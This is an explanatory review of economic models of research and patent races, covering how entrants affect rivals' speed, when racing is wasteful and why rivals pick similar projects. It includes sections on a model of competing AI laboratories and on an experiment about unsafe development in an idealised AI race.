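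Reinganum considers pay-as-you-go costs the more realistic assumption, because firms can and would stop work once a rival had beaten them to a patent. But many projects have both up-front and pay-as-you-go costs, and a laboratory's response depends on which kind determines its speed. A laboratory that pays a large fee to start and then chooses how many people to hire each month will respond as Lee and Wilde predict, since the start-up fee is F in their model. A laboratory whose pace depends on the size of the machine it bought at the start is closer to Loury's firm, and may be unable to respond if it learns of the newcomer after buying the machine.

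A group can respond only to a rival it knows about. The calculations for both models assume that every group knows how many are racing. If the newcomer works in secret and the others don't expect it, they will keep working at the same pace, so the column without a response applies.

### When the losers also gain

A firm that loses the race often still benefits, perhaps by copying the winner's product or using the result in its own work. This can reverse Lee and Wilde's conclusion that each firm speeds up when another joins, even if firms pay for research in the same way.

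The rule about winning now still holds, so a firm works harder when J, the value of still being in the race, falls. But the effect of a new rival on J now depends on what losing pays. If losing pays nothing, a rival's success hurts the firm. If losing pays L, and L is more than J, a rival's success helps the firm, because the firm stops spending and gets more than staying in the race was worth. A new rival then raises J, and the firm slows down. Hoernig shows that firms' rates rise with the number of firms if J is greater than L and fall if J is smaller.

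Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, reaches the same condition for a race between two firms and gives two numerical examples. In the first, the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the race is expected to last three years. In the second, the loser can copy the result at once for free, so both firms get 0.23 whichever succeeds. Each firm's arrival rate is then less than half as high, and the race is expected to last almost seven years.

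The effect of adding a third firm to Doraszelski's examples, with the same payoffs for each firm, depends heavily on who benefits from the result. When the winner takes everything, the expected time falls from 3 years to about 1.8, a cut of 41 percent. When everyone benefits equally, it falls from about 6.9 years to 5.7, a cut of 17 percent, because each of the original firms lowers its rate by 19 percent. That is about half the cut there would be if the original two kept their rates unchanged. These figures, too, are illustrative calculations rather than Doraszelski's.

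They leave out a further reason to slow down. If firms sell competing copies of the same product, each earns less as the number of firms grows. Reinganum models a simple market in which imitation is free and every firm earns 4P/(n + 1)² after the discovery, where n is the number of firms and P is what a patent would have been worth. That is 44 percent of P with two firms and 25 percent with three. Each firm's effort falls as n rises, and in the limit of very many firms, none does any research because there is nothing left to earn. Reinganum concludes that when imitators can capture some of the benefits, more rivals may either hasten or delay the result.

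A free software library doesn't lose value as more groups use it, but the groups that don't finish first also benefit from it especially strongly. This encourages each group to wait for another to build it rather than race.

### Groups that have not yet entered

So far n has been fixed from outside. In practice, groups decide whether to enter, and a newcomer may change that decision for others.

Loury finds that if research has diminishing returns from the first dollar and entry is free, every additional firm can expect some profit, however small, so firms keep entering without limit. Entry is also unlimited in Reinganum's model when the patent is perfect. The number of firms stays finite only if each firm faces some cost that it can't avoid by working slowly. Initial increasing returns limit entry in Loury's model, and the fixed cost F limits it in Lee and Wilde's.

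In the square-root example under Lee and Wilde's rule, each group's expected profit before the fixed cost is V/(2n − 1).

| Number of groups | Expected profit of each, as a share of the prize | Expected profit after an entry cost of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 14.3% | −0.7% |
| 5 | 11.1% | −3.9% |

With an entry cost of 15 percent of the prize, three groups enter. A fourth stays out because it would expect to lose a little. Under Loury's rule, four groups would enter at the same cost, because each would expect a profit of 15.6 percent of the prize before paying it.

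Suppose that a funder, wanting the result sooner, pays the entry cost of a fourth group. If the other three have already paid theirs, they will stay in the race. They would not have entered had they known about the fourth, but they can't recover the entry cost and still expect to earn something by continuing. With four groups racing instead of three, the expected time to the result falls by 30 percent.

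If at least one of the three groups has not yet paid its entry cost, that group can see that it would lose money as one of four, so it stays out. Three groups race, as they would have without the funder, and the expected arrival time does not change. The funder has paid the entry cost of the third group in the race, and any benefit of the grant has to come from what the displaced group's people do instead.

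A review of the grant would probably miss that it drove out another group. The reviewer would see three groups at work, one of them funded, and might ask how long the other two would have taken alone at the same pace. They would have taken 50% longer, which suggests that the grant cut the waiting time by a third. In fact the grant had no effect on the waiting time, because the funded group replaced one that would otherwise have been working. Multiplying the funded group's chance of being first by its average lead gives the same wrong answer.

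A funded group can delay the result if it is less capable than the group it displaces. Suppose that entry costs 17 percent of the prize, so that exactly three equal groups would still enter, and that the funded newcomer has to spend twice as much as the others to reach any given arrival rate. If all three of the others also entered, each would expect a profit of only 16.4 percent of the prize before the entry cost, so one of them stays out. The remaining two and the newcomer then take 23 percent longer, on average, than the original three would have.

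If the entry cost were 15 percent instead, the same weak newcomer would displace nobody, since 16.4 percent is enough to keep all three in. Displacement is hard to predict even in a very simple model, because it depends on how close the last group to enter is to breaking even, which outsiders rarely know.

A funder might raise the prize instead. In the 15 percent example, a prize just over 5 percent larger would let a fourth group join without displacing anyone, and would cut the expected time by about a third. The effect is this large only because the fourth group was already close to breaking even. Hoernig studied a real proposal of this kind, a single patent for the whole European Union, which would raise the winner's reward and merge separate national or regional races into one. If the number of firms is fixed and a firm would rather still be racing than have lost, each firm works harder.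 If firms choose whether to take part, the invention still arrives sooner, but possibly with fewer firms each doing more research.

Hoernig also finds that firms with different research costs or expected profits will be in the same race only by chance, because firms keep entering until the weaker kind can no longer cover its costs. The same reasoning suggests that a strong newcomer is most likely to displace the group with the poorest prospects. The result would then probably come somewhat sooner, but by less than the newcomer's speed alone would imply.

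### Competing AI laboratories

Gan's working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) examines how the number of competing AI laboratories affects the pace of each. It draws on patent-race models but adds a shared danger, which gives every laboratory a reason to slow down.

Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable, and keeps that share throughout. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes before its rivals has better odds of winning a commercial prize, and in the main example a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. But faster progress leaves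 less time for safety research, and a catastrophe caused by any one laboratory destroys what all of them stood to gain.

A laboratory's finishing time does not depend on luck, so having more laboratories does not by itself make an early finish more likely. A newcomer can bring the end of the takeoff period forward only by changing the laboratories' pace.

Gan measures each laboratory's impatience by a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before the laboratory will accept it. For N equal laboratories the hurdle is

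N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π/(Π + N × B),

where r is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize, B is what each laboratory is worth without it, and κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning. The hurdle always rises with N. Each laboratory creates one Nth of the total danger, so when there are more of them, a laboratory that slows down alone removes less of it. There is also one more rival from which to take the prize.

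| Laboratories | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |

On these figures, the third laboratory shortens the takeoff period by 35 percent and the fourth by 19 percent. A fifth has no effect, because the others are already at the maximum.

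The numbers are an illustrative calibration, as Gan says, not estimates of how any real laboratory behaves. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The row for three laboratories is an input, because Gan assumed that three racing laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research and chose κ to match. The other two rows follow from the formula with that value of κ. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour.

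The direction of the result also depends on an assumption. Gan holds the total danger at a given research share constant as laboratories join, so each newcomer in effect makes the others less dangerous. It seems at least as natural to suppose that every laboratory brings its own danger, and Gan works out that case too. A laboratory that slows down then removes the same amount of danger however many others there are, and only the competition for the prize varies with N. With the prize three times as large as B, the hurdle rises from 7.5 percent a month for two laboratories to 8.3 for three, then falls to 8.0 for four, so the fourth laboratory makes the others slightly slower. The total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because there are more sources of it.

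Gan also considers what happens when one of three laboratories slows down on its own. If it cuts its research share from 50 percent to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35 percent. Their reaction to a small change depends on Π/B, the size of the prize compared with the rest of what they have to lose. They slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of laboratories, and speed up if it is smaller. In the main example both quantities equal 3, so the others don't react to a small change, but they would if the prize were modestly larger or smaller.

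In this model, a new laboratory brings its own computing power and takes none from existing laboratories. If it hired its rivals' researchers or outbid its rivals for chips, it would also slow them directly. Neither Gan's formula nor the patent-race models include this effect.

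## Does a newcomer matter if another group is already ahead?

Loury, and later Lee and Wilde, modelled races in which past work does not affect a group's chance of discovery, so no group is ever ahead of another. *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers's 1985 doctoral thesis, concludes that models of this kind are "not really models of races at all". When past work does count, a newcomer facing an established leader may change nothing, or it may make the leader work much harder.

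### When any lead is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) sets out three small models. In the first, two firms pay the same cost per month, neither can change its pace, and each firm's chance of making the discovery in a given month rises with its experience. The prize is large enough to reward one firm working alone, but if both carried on until one of them won, each would expect a loss. One firm starts first, and the other then stays out, however short the head start. The paper calls this ε-preemption, after the symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

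Research in this model loses money at first, because the arrival rate is low, and becomes profitable only as experience builds up. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where it could expect a profit from then on even with a rival in the race, and after that it would never quit. The follower, with slightly less experience, would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this. The follower therefore does better never to start, since it would take the early losses and quit before its research became profitable.

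The follower stays out even if its chance of finishing first would have been almost as good as the leader's. If the prize could support two firms, both would race. The argument also fails if a firm can commit to continuing whatever happens, because a follower that did so might drive out the leader.

### Overtaking in two stages

The second model divides the work into a preliminary invention and a patentable design. Each stage involves luck, and everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage. A follower that gets lucky there jumps ahead, and the former leader may then be the one to give up.

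Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance per month of completing its current stage, so each stage takes ten months on average. Work costs each group $90,000 a month, the prize is $2 million and nobody discounts the future. A lone group would take 20 months on average to complete both stages and expect a profit of $200,000. If two groups both worked until one finished, the race would last 12.5 months on average, and each group would expect to lose $125,000.

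If a newcomer arrives after the earlier group has completed the first stage, the earlier group needs another ten months on average. The newcomer has an even chance of completing its own first stage before the earlier group finishes. This attempt would take five months and cost $450,000 on average. Drawing level would be worth $550,000, which is an even chance of the $2 million prize less another five months' costs. An even chance of $550,000, less the $450,000 cost, is an expected loss of $175,000, so the newcomer stays out. The result still arrives after ten months on average.

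If the earlier group is still in the first stage, its past months give it no advantage, because the chance of finishing a stage doesn't depend on the time already spent on it. Both groups work until one finishes the first stage, after five months on average, and the other quits. The earlier group is as likely to quit as the newcomer. The second stage is worth $1.1 million to the group that continues alone, so an even chance of reaching it first is worth $550,000. That exceeds the newcomer's cost of $450,000, so it enters, and the expected time to a result falls from 20 months to 15.

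Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a first stage in which experience does matter. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower stays out, races until a certain date, or keeps going unless the leader completes the first stage early. The date matters because an early breakthrough by the follower drives the leader out, but a leader with enough experience will continue even if the follower completes the stage first. Catching up therefore becomes less valuable as time passes.

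### What each group can observe

The third model has no luck, but each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take one step toward the result, take two steps at more than twice the cost, or do nothing. It chooses without knowing what its rival is doing in the same period. If both would reach the finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

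Suppose that taking one step in a quarter costs $100,000, taking two in the same quarter costs $300,000, and the prize is $1.6 million. The leader has two steps left. Working alone, it would take one step a quarter and finish in two quarters.

A newcomer that needs four steps is two behind a leader that needs two. Even if it took two steps while the leader took one, it would still be behind, so it gives up. The leader finishes in two quarters, as it would have without the newcomer.

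A newcomer that needs three steps could draw level by taking two steps while the leader takes one. The leader can't safely go slowly every time, but if it always went fast, the newcomer would give up and the extra expense would be wasted. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. Drawing level is worth $500,000 to the newcomer, which would then have an even chance of the prize and two more steps to pay for. It will spend $300,000 on the attempt only if the leader goes slowly at least 60 percent of the time. The leader earns $1.3 million by going fast. By going slowly, it earns $1.4 million if the newcomer has given up and expects $400,000 if it hasn't, so the two options are equally good when the newcomer gives up 90 percent of the time.

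The leader therefore takes both steps at once 40 percent of the time, which cuts the expected time to a result from two quarters to 1.6. The newcomer wins 3 percent of the time, and never in an earlier quarter than the leader would have finished, so it brings the result sooner only by making the leader work faster.

Raising the prize to $2 million would make the leader go fast 57 percent of the time against a newcomer one step behind, but would make no difference against a newcomer two steps behind.

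The follower keeps competing only because firms observe their rivals with a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if firms can observe each other twice as often and adjust their effort in steps half as large, the follower competes only if its gap is at most half the previous limit. As the delay shrinks to nothing, any lead is again enough to end the contest. In this model, a follower puts pressure on the leader only if the leader knows the follower exists but can't watch its progress closely.

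### How effort varies with the gap

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study a race without luck in which two competitors take turns to move, and reach a conclusion close to the 1983 paper's. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect of competition on it comes only at the start. But being ahead depends on how much each competitor values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it works, as well as on its distance from the finish.

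In the thesis, Vickers gives an example in which turns come very quickly. If progress is proportional to the square root of spending and both groups are equally patient, a group that values the prize four times as much as its rival can be almost twice as far from the finish and still cause the rival to give up. A well-funded newcomer that values the result highly may therefore be in the stronger position from the day it starts, even if it is further from the finish.

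The pattern is more gradual when luck plays a part. Vickers calculates the effort of two identical groups in a race with up to three stages, where a group's effort sets its chance of completing the next stage and the cost rises with the square of effort. The table scales effort so that it equals 100 when both groups have one stage left. The chances of winning follow from the effort figures.

| Leader's stages left | Follower's stages left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
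|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 57 | 38 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 25 | 10 | 94% |
| 2 | 2 | 54 | 54 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 29 | 77% |

In the model, a leader with one stage left works more than twice as hard when its rival is one stage behind as when it is two behind. The closer rival also works harder and wins more often. Together these effects cut the expected time to a result by 60 percent. The model can't be used to estimate how much time either rival saves compared with no rival, because it leaves out discounting, and without discounting a lone group has no reason to hurry.

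*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds the same pattern in a simpler race: the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) also finds this pattern in a two-stage race between two firms, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

In all these models, competition is fiercest between close rivals. They differ in what happens to a follower that has fallen behind. In the 1983 paper it can give up at once, leaving the leader to proceed at the pace it would choose alone. In Vickers's race with luck, the follower slows down but never stops, and the leader eases off but still takes the follower into account. The difference probably comes from the cost of a small effort. In Vickers's race a very small effort costs almost nothing, so it is always worth keeping some chance of winning.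 In the 1983 models, any firm that stays active has to pay a minimum amount each period. A laboratory with high fixed running costs is closer to the 1983 models, and two researchers working on a side project are closer to Vickers's.

Laboratory evidence gives the gradual version only limited support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model by having people compete in a multi-stage race. Tied competitors did invest more near the end, but investment tended to rise with progress anyway, so the tie may not have been the cause. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and rivalry did not fade away as the gap widened.

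### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave when they fall behind in a race over a risky technology. The 471 participants signed up through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

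The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, while a single round paid 0.6 to 2.4 units. A winner or a tied company could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the company's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

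The results supported neither of the experimenters' preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. They chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, but the experimenters added that version after seeing the earlier results.

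The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a model without interactions between the variables.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, each extra step a participant was ahead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). In the model without interactions, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The full model's coefficients point the same way for rounds after both participants chose Unsafe.

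The rules may also have encouraged participants who were behind to choose Unsafe for a reason other than fear of losing. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a participant who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe.

The experiment is only a weak test of the race models. It can't show whether a small lead makes a follower give up, because participants could not drop out. It also can't show whether a rival brings a result sooner, because every participant had a rival and the race ended at a random time instead of when someone reached a finish line. Unsafe development is also an imperfect stand-in for effort, because it earned participants more in each round, whereas the models assume that speed is expensive. The most relevant finding is that participants responded to their opponents' choices, which suggests that people adjust their pace to what they can see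 a rival doing. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this is an association and does not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

### A group that starts late

In the two-stage example, a late group stays out when it would expect to lose money, but a group with a grant may continue anyway. The table gives the expected time to a result, in months from the newcomer's arrival, with the same costs and prize as before. In the last column, neither group reacts to the other's progress.

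| Earlier group's position | No newcomer | Newcomer quits if it expects a loss | Newcomer never quits, and the earlier group knows | Newcomer never quits, and the earlier group doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the first stage | 20 | 15 | 20 | 12.5 |
| In the second stage | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the earlier group is in the second stage, the grant saves 2.5 months. The newcomer has a one-in-four chance of overtaking, and when it does, it brings the result ten months sooner on average. The earlier group expects enough profit to stay in the race, so the saving is the same whether or not that group knows about the newcomer.

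If the earlier group is still in the first stage, the time saved by the grant depends on whether that group knows about the newcomer. If it knows, it leaves, because it would expect to lose $37,500 by staying in against a rival that will never quit. The newcomer then needs 20 months on average, as the earlier group would have, so the grant saves no time. If the earlier group doesn't know about the newcomer, both keep working and the grant saves 7.5 months.

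Visibility has the opposite effect in the example where the leader has two steps left and the newcomer has three, because the leader works faster only because it knows that someone may be catching up. A leader that is close to finishing and can easily speed up will probably do so when a rival appears, while one that barely expects to break even may drop out. A funder would want to know which of these the leader resembles before announcing a grant to a late starter.

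## When is racing wasteful?

A group that works faster in a race gets the result sooner and sometimes wins a prize that would have gone to a rival. Society benefits from the earlier result but not from the change of winner, so groups may spend more on speed than it is worth to society. Too many groups may also enter the race, and they may choose methods that are too similar.

### Speed at a rival's expense

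In Loury's model, each firm keeps investing until another dollar raises its expected prize by exactly a dollar. Suppose that the prize, V, equals the full value of the result to society, and that n equal firms each have an arrival rate of h. Each firm then stops investing when

V × h′ × ((n − 1)h + r)/(nh + r)² = 1,

where h′ is the extra arrival rate that another dollar buys and r is the discount rate. A planner who chose for all the firms would maximize the discounted value of the result minus everyone's spending, V × nh/(nh + r) − nx, and would stop when

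V × h′ × r/(nh + r)² = 1.

The only difference is the term (n − 1)h, which measures what a faster firm gains by winning when a rival would otherwise have won. The rivals lose the same amount, so the planner leaves it out. If two firms each have an arrival rate of 5 percent a month and the discount rate is 1 percent a month, a firm's return on extra speed is six times society's. The last dollar each firm spends produces a dollar for the firm but only 17 cents for society. Loury concludes that, with the number of firms fixed, each firm invests more than a planner would choose.

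The table compares the two outcomes when the arrival rate is proportional to the square root of spending. The discount rate is still 1 percent, and costs are set so that each competing firm chooses an arrival rate of 5 percent a month.

| | Two competing firms | Same two firms under a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrival (months) | 10.0 | 19.2 |
| Discounted value of the result (% of V) | 90.9 | 83.9 |
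| Total spending (% of V) | 24.8 | 6.7 |
| Value minus spending (% of V) | 66.1 | 77.2 |

Competition brings the result about nine months sooner. That is worth 7 percent of V, but the firms spend an extra 18 percent of V to achieve it.

Firms that pay month by month also ignore their rivals' losses. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm that succeeds gains V − J, where J is the value of still being in the race, and each rival loses J. In the earlier square-root example for that model, J is V/(2n − 1), so the rivals' losses add up to exactly half of the winner's gain, however many firms there are.

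Dasgupta and Maskin find excessive spending in a different model, in which two groups choose how good a result to aim for and society uses only the better result. If one group has invested heavily and will probably do very well, society gains little when the second group invests heavily too, but the second group may still gain a lot because it might win.

### Too many entrants

The same problem affects decisions to enter. Suppose a group needs 24 months on average to produce a result and discovery is memoryless. Each group pays $100,000 to enter and nothing afterwards. The winner receives $650,000, and each month sooner that the result arrives is worth $60,000 to its users.

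| Number of groups | Expected prize of the last to join | Value of the time it saves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $325,000 | $720,000 |
| 3 | $217,000 | $240,000 |
| 4 | $163,000 | $120,000 |
| 5 | $130,000 | $72,000 |
| 6 | $108,000 | $48,000 |
| 7 | $93,000 | $34,000 |

Six groups enter, because a seventh would expect to lose money. A planner would stop at four, because the fifth and sixth groups together cost $200,000 and bring the result two months sooner, which is worth $120,000.

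Entry is most likely to be excessive in a crowded field. Doubling the number of groups halves the prize a newcomer can expect, but cuts the time it saves to about a quarter. In this example, the time saved is worth more than the expected prize for the second and third groups, but less from the fourth group on.

The six groups spend $600,000 competing for a $650,000 prize, so competition uses up nearly all of the profit. Dasgupta and Maskin credit Dasgupta and Stiglitz with this explanation of why free entry can go wrong. With a prize of $350,000, too few groups would enter rather than too many. Only three would enter, although a fourth would save time worth more than its cost.

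Scientists who compete for credit face similar choices. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) gives the example of three linguists, Alice, Bob and Carol, who could each try to decode a newly discovered sequence of ancient symbols. Success brings credit worth 20, and joining the race costs 4. Anyone who joins also gives up other research while the race lasts. Alice is twice as fast as Bob, and Carol is slightly slower than Bob.

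Working alone, Alice would expect a net payoff of 11. If Bob joins, he expects 1 and Alice's expected payoff drops to 6. Their combined expected payoff falls by 4, which is Bob's entry cost. The expected cost of the research they give up doesn't change, as in any memoryless race where work stops at the first success. Carol stays out because she would expect to lose about 0.8.

Bob's entry cuts the expected time to a solution by a third. If Alice alone would need six months on average, the two of them need four. His entry is worthwhile for society only if other people value having the answer two months sooner at 4 or more, a fifth of the credit at stake. Bob enters whether or not they do, because he expects to gain 1.

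### When the prize is too small

This changes if the winner collects only part of the result's value. Medical researchers, for example, may earn far less from a treatment than it is worth to patients, which can leave them with too little reason to work fast.

If the winner's prize is a fraction s of the value to society, competing firms invest the right amount when

s × ((n − 1)h + r) = r,

where h is the arrival rate that the planner would choose. In the two-firm square-root example, s is about 28 percent. The firms do too much research if the winner collects more than that and too little if it collects less. With six firms, the figure is about 13 percent. A firm with no rivals would need to collect the full value.

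Competition can therefore make up for a small prize. A planner who couldn't raise the prize might welcome rivalry that would be wasteful if the winner captured the full value of the result.

The evidence suggests that prizes are usually worth much less than the social value of the result. Gilbert, who reviews research on competition and innovation, reports that studies find the social return to R&D is higher than the private return. That is a reason to want more R&D in general, but it does not show that any particular race has too few participants. An industry may neglect some problems and have too many firms working on others, so the average returns in these studies could be high even if the last firm to enter a popular race added almost nothing.

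Effort can also be too low when losing is worth more to a firm than staying in the race, as in Doraszelski's example with free copying. Each firm ignores the benefit that its success would bring its rivals, so together they do less research than is in their joint interest. The argument that racing causes too much effort is therefore strongest when the winner takes most of the prize and the prize is close to the result's full value.

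Dasgupta and Maskin assume both and hold the number of groups fixed, which isolates the effect of rivalry. They say it is unresolved whether markets spend too much on research overall.

### Breakthroughs at any date

Loury's comparison assumes that each firm has a constant arrival rate. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves a similar result without that assumption. In its model, each firm chooses how likely it is to have succeeded by each date. It might choose near-certain success in the third year, or a small chance of success next month and a long wait otherwise. It can also accept some chance of never succeeding. More ambitious choices cost more, and the winner takes the whole prize.

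A firm that succeeds at time t collects the prize if no rival has succeeded by then. Its expected gain from a success at that date is

V(t) × (1 − H(t))ⁿ⁻¹,

where V(t) is the discounted value of the prize and H(t) is the chance that any one rival has succeeded by time t. The planner counts the same gain but subtracts the discounted value of what the rivals would have delivered later.

Suppose a firm succeeds after 12 months and its rival would have succeeded after 18. With a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the firm receives a prize worth 89 percent of its undiscounted value. Society gains only from having the result six months sooner, which is worth 5 percent of that undiscounted value. The firm's reward is therefore about 17 times the value it adds.

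Whitmeyer compares the firms' choices with those of a planner. The planner values the first breakthrough at the discounted prize, subtracts every firm's costs, and must assign all firms the same distribution of success dates. By any date, each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded under competition as under the planner. The chance that at least one firm has succeeded is also at least as high, so the first breakthrough comes no later on average under competition.

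The theorem covers a fixed number of identical firms whose success dates are independent of one another. It assumes that each equal increase in the chance of success by a given date costs at least as much as the one before, and that immediate success would cost more than the prize is worth. These conditions are fairly mild and allow many patterns of discovery that Loury's model leaves out.

The choice of planner matters more. Whitmeyer's planner can't treat firms differently, so it can't close some of them, or tell one to aim for an early breakthrough and another to work slowly as insurance. It also ignores benefits beyond the prize. If users gain much more from the result than the winner does, the competitive date could be about right or even too late.

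### Riskier projects

A race can also affect how much risk groups take. Society keeps only the best result, so it often gains when a group takes a chance on an exceptional one. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competing groups still take too much risk in many cases.

In their example, two firms choose how to develop a product. A cautious project gives a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. A risky project has the same average but ranges from 3 to 6. If the better product earns an amount equal to its quality and the other earns nothing, the expected payoffs before costs are as follows.

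| | Both firms cautious | Firm A risky, firm B cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's expected payoff | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| Firm B's expected payoff | 2.33 | 2.28 |
| Expected quality of the better product | 4.67 | 4.89 |

By choosing the risky project, firm A gains 0.28 and society gains 0.22. The remaining 0.06 comes from firm B. With a quality of 5, firm B would have been certain to beat a cautious rival, but now it can lose to a 6. If the risky project cost an extra 0.25, firm A would still choose it, although society would be better off if it didn't.

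The conclusion holds only if the chance of a result doesn't fall too quickly as its quality rises. If exceptional results are extremely rare, a group that gambles on them takes little from its rivals.

### Why rivals choose similar projects

In both Loury's and Whitmeyer's models, one group's success is independent of another's, but real groups often use the same methods and fail for the same reasons. Correlation measures how strongly their outcomes are related. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent, 1 if equally capable groups always succeed or fail together, and negative if one group tends to succeed where the other fails.

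If two projects each succeed with probability 0.5 and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75 − 0.25ρ.

| Correlation | At least one succeeds | Both succeed | Share of solved problems that both solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first and last rows match the earlier even-chance example. At a correlation of 0.5, the second group adds 12.5 percentage points, half as much as an independent group would.

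An unusual approach can therefore be worth funding even if it will probably fail. If one group has a 50 percent chance of success, adding an independent group with a 25 percent chance would raise the chance of a solution to 62.5 percent. Adding a group with a 50 percent chance would raise it by the same amount if the two groups' outcomes had a correlation of 0.5.

A second group also saves less time when it is similar to the first. In the earlier engineering example, where each group takes between 9 and 15 months, an independent second group saves one month on average. If a shared obstacle makes both groups finish on the same date half the time, and their dates are otherwise independent, the average saving falls to half a month.

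The correlation can be negative when only one method works and nobody knows which. If exactly one of two methods works and two groups each try a different one, one of them will certainly solve the problem, but if they try the same method, both may fail. Dasgupta and Maskin mention this possibility for basic research.

Groups in a race have some reason to choose different methods, because a group is sure of the prize if only its method works. But this reason is too weak. Suppose two groups use the same standard method, which has a 50 percent chance of working for both and otherwise works for neither. If it works, each group is equally likely to win, so each has a 25 percent chance of the prize. Now suppose one group could switch to an independent method that works 30 percent of the time, and that the groups would still be equally likely to win if both methods worked. Switching would raise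 the chance that at least one group succeeds from 50 to 65 percent, but it would lower that group's own chance of the prize to 22.5 percent.

| | Both use the standard method | One switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is solved | 50% | 65% |
| Expected prize of the group that could switch | 25% | 22.5% |
| Expected prize of the other group | 25% | 42.5% |

The switch would benefit society but hurt the group that made it. Most of the benefit would go to the rival, which would win the whole prize if only the standard method worked. The group would switch only if the unusual method had more than a one-in-three chance of working, although any chance above zero would benefit society if the methods cost the same.

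Dasgupta and Maskin prove a general version for two groups that choose projects along a line. Projects closer together are more correlated, and projects farther from the middle are more unusual. In one case unusual projects cost more, and in the other they succeed less often. In both, the groups choose projects closer together than a planner would want. The second case doesn't require the winner to capture the full social value or the groups to be indifferent to risk.

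The conclusion depends on unusual projects having a disadvantage. If moving away from a rival only reduced the correlation, both groups and the planner would want the projects as far apart as possible. The conclusion therefore applies best to fields where an unconventional approach requires new equipment, lacks established techniques or has a lower chance of working.

Counting simultaneous discoveries can't show whether groups are too alike. The table of correlations shows that even two independent groups will both solve a third of the problems that at least one of them solves. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that we should ask whether there are more such cases than a good research portfolio would produce. The historical record also leaves out most groups that worked on a problem and failed, so it tends to understate how much effort was duplicated. From theory alone, Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively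 conclude that academics' projects are "far too similar".

### How credit can spread scientists out

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens viewed competition for credit more favourably. In their work, a scientist who wants to be first has a reason to leave a crowded approach for one with fewer competitors. Bergstrom and colleagues trace this line of thought to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce, and describe it as an attempt to understand how apparently odd features of scientific credit affect the division of labour.

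Suppose nine equally able scientists can choose between two methods. Method A has a 60 percent chance of being right and method B a 30 percent chance, and they can't both be right. Scientists who cared only about using the most promising method would all choose A, and the problem would go unsolved whenever B was right.

Scientists who want credit would behave differently. If all nine used A, each would have a 6.7 percent chance of being first. One who moved to B would have a 30 percent chance, so scientists would move until six were using A and three were using B, when each would have a 10 percent chance. The chance of an eventual solution would rise from 60 to 90 percent.

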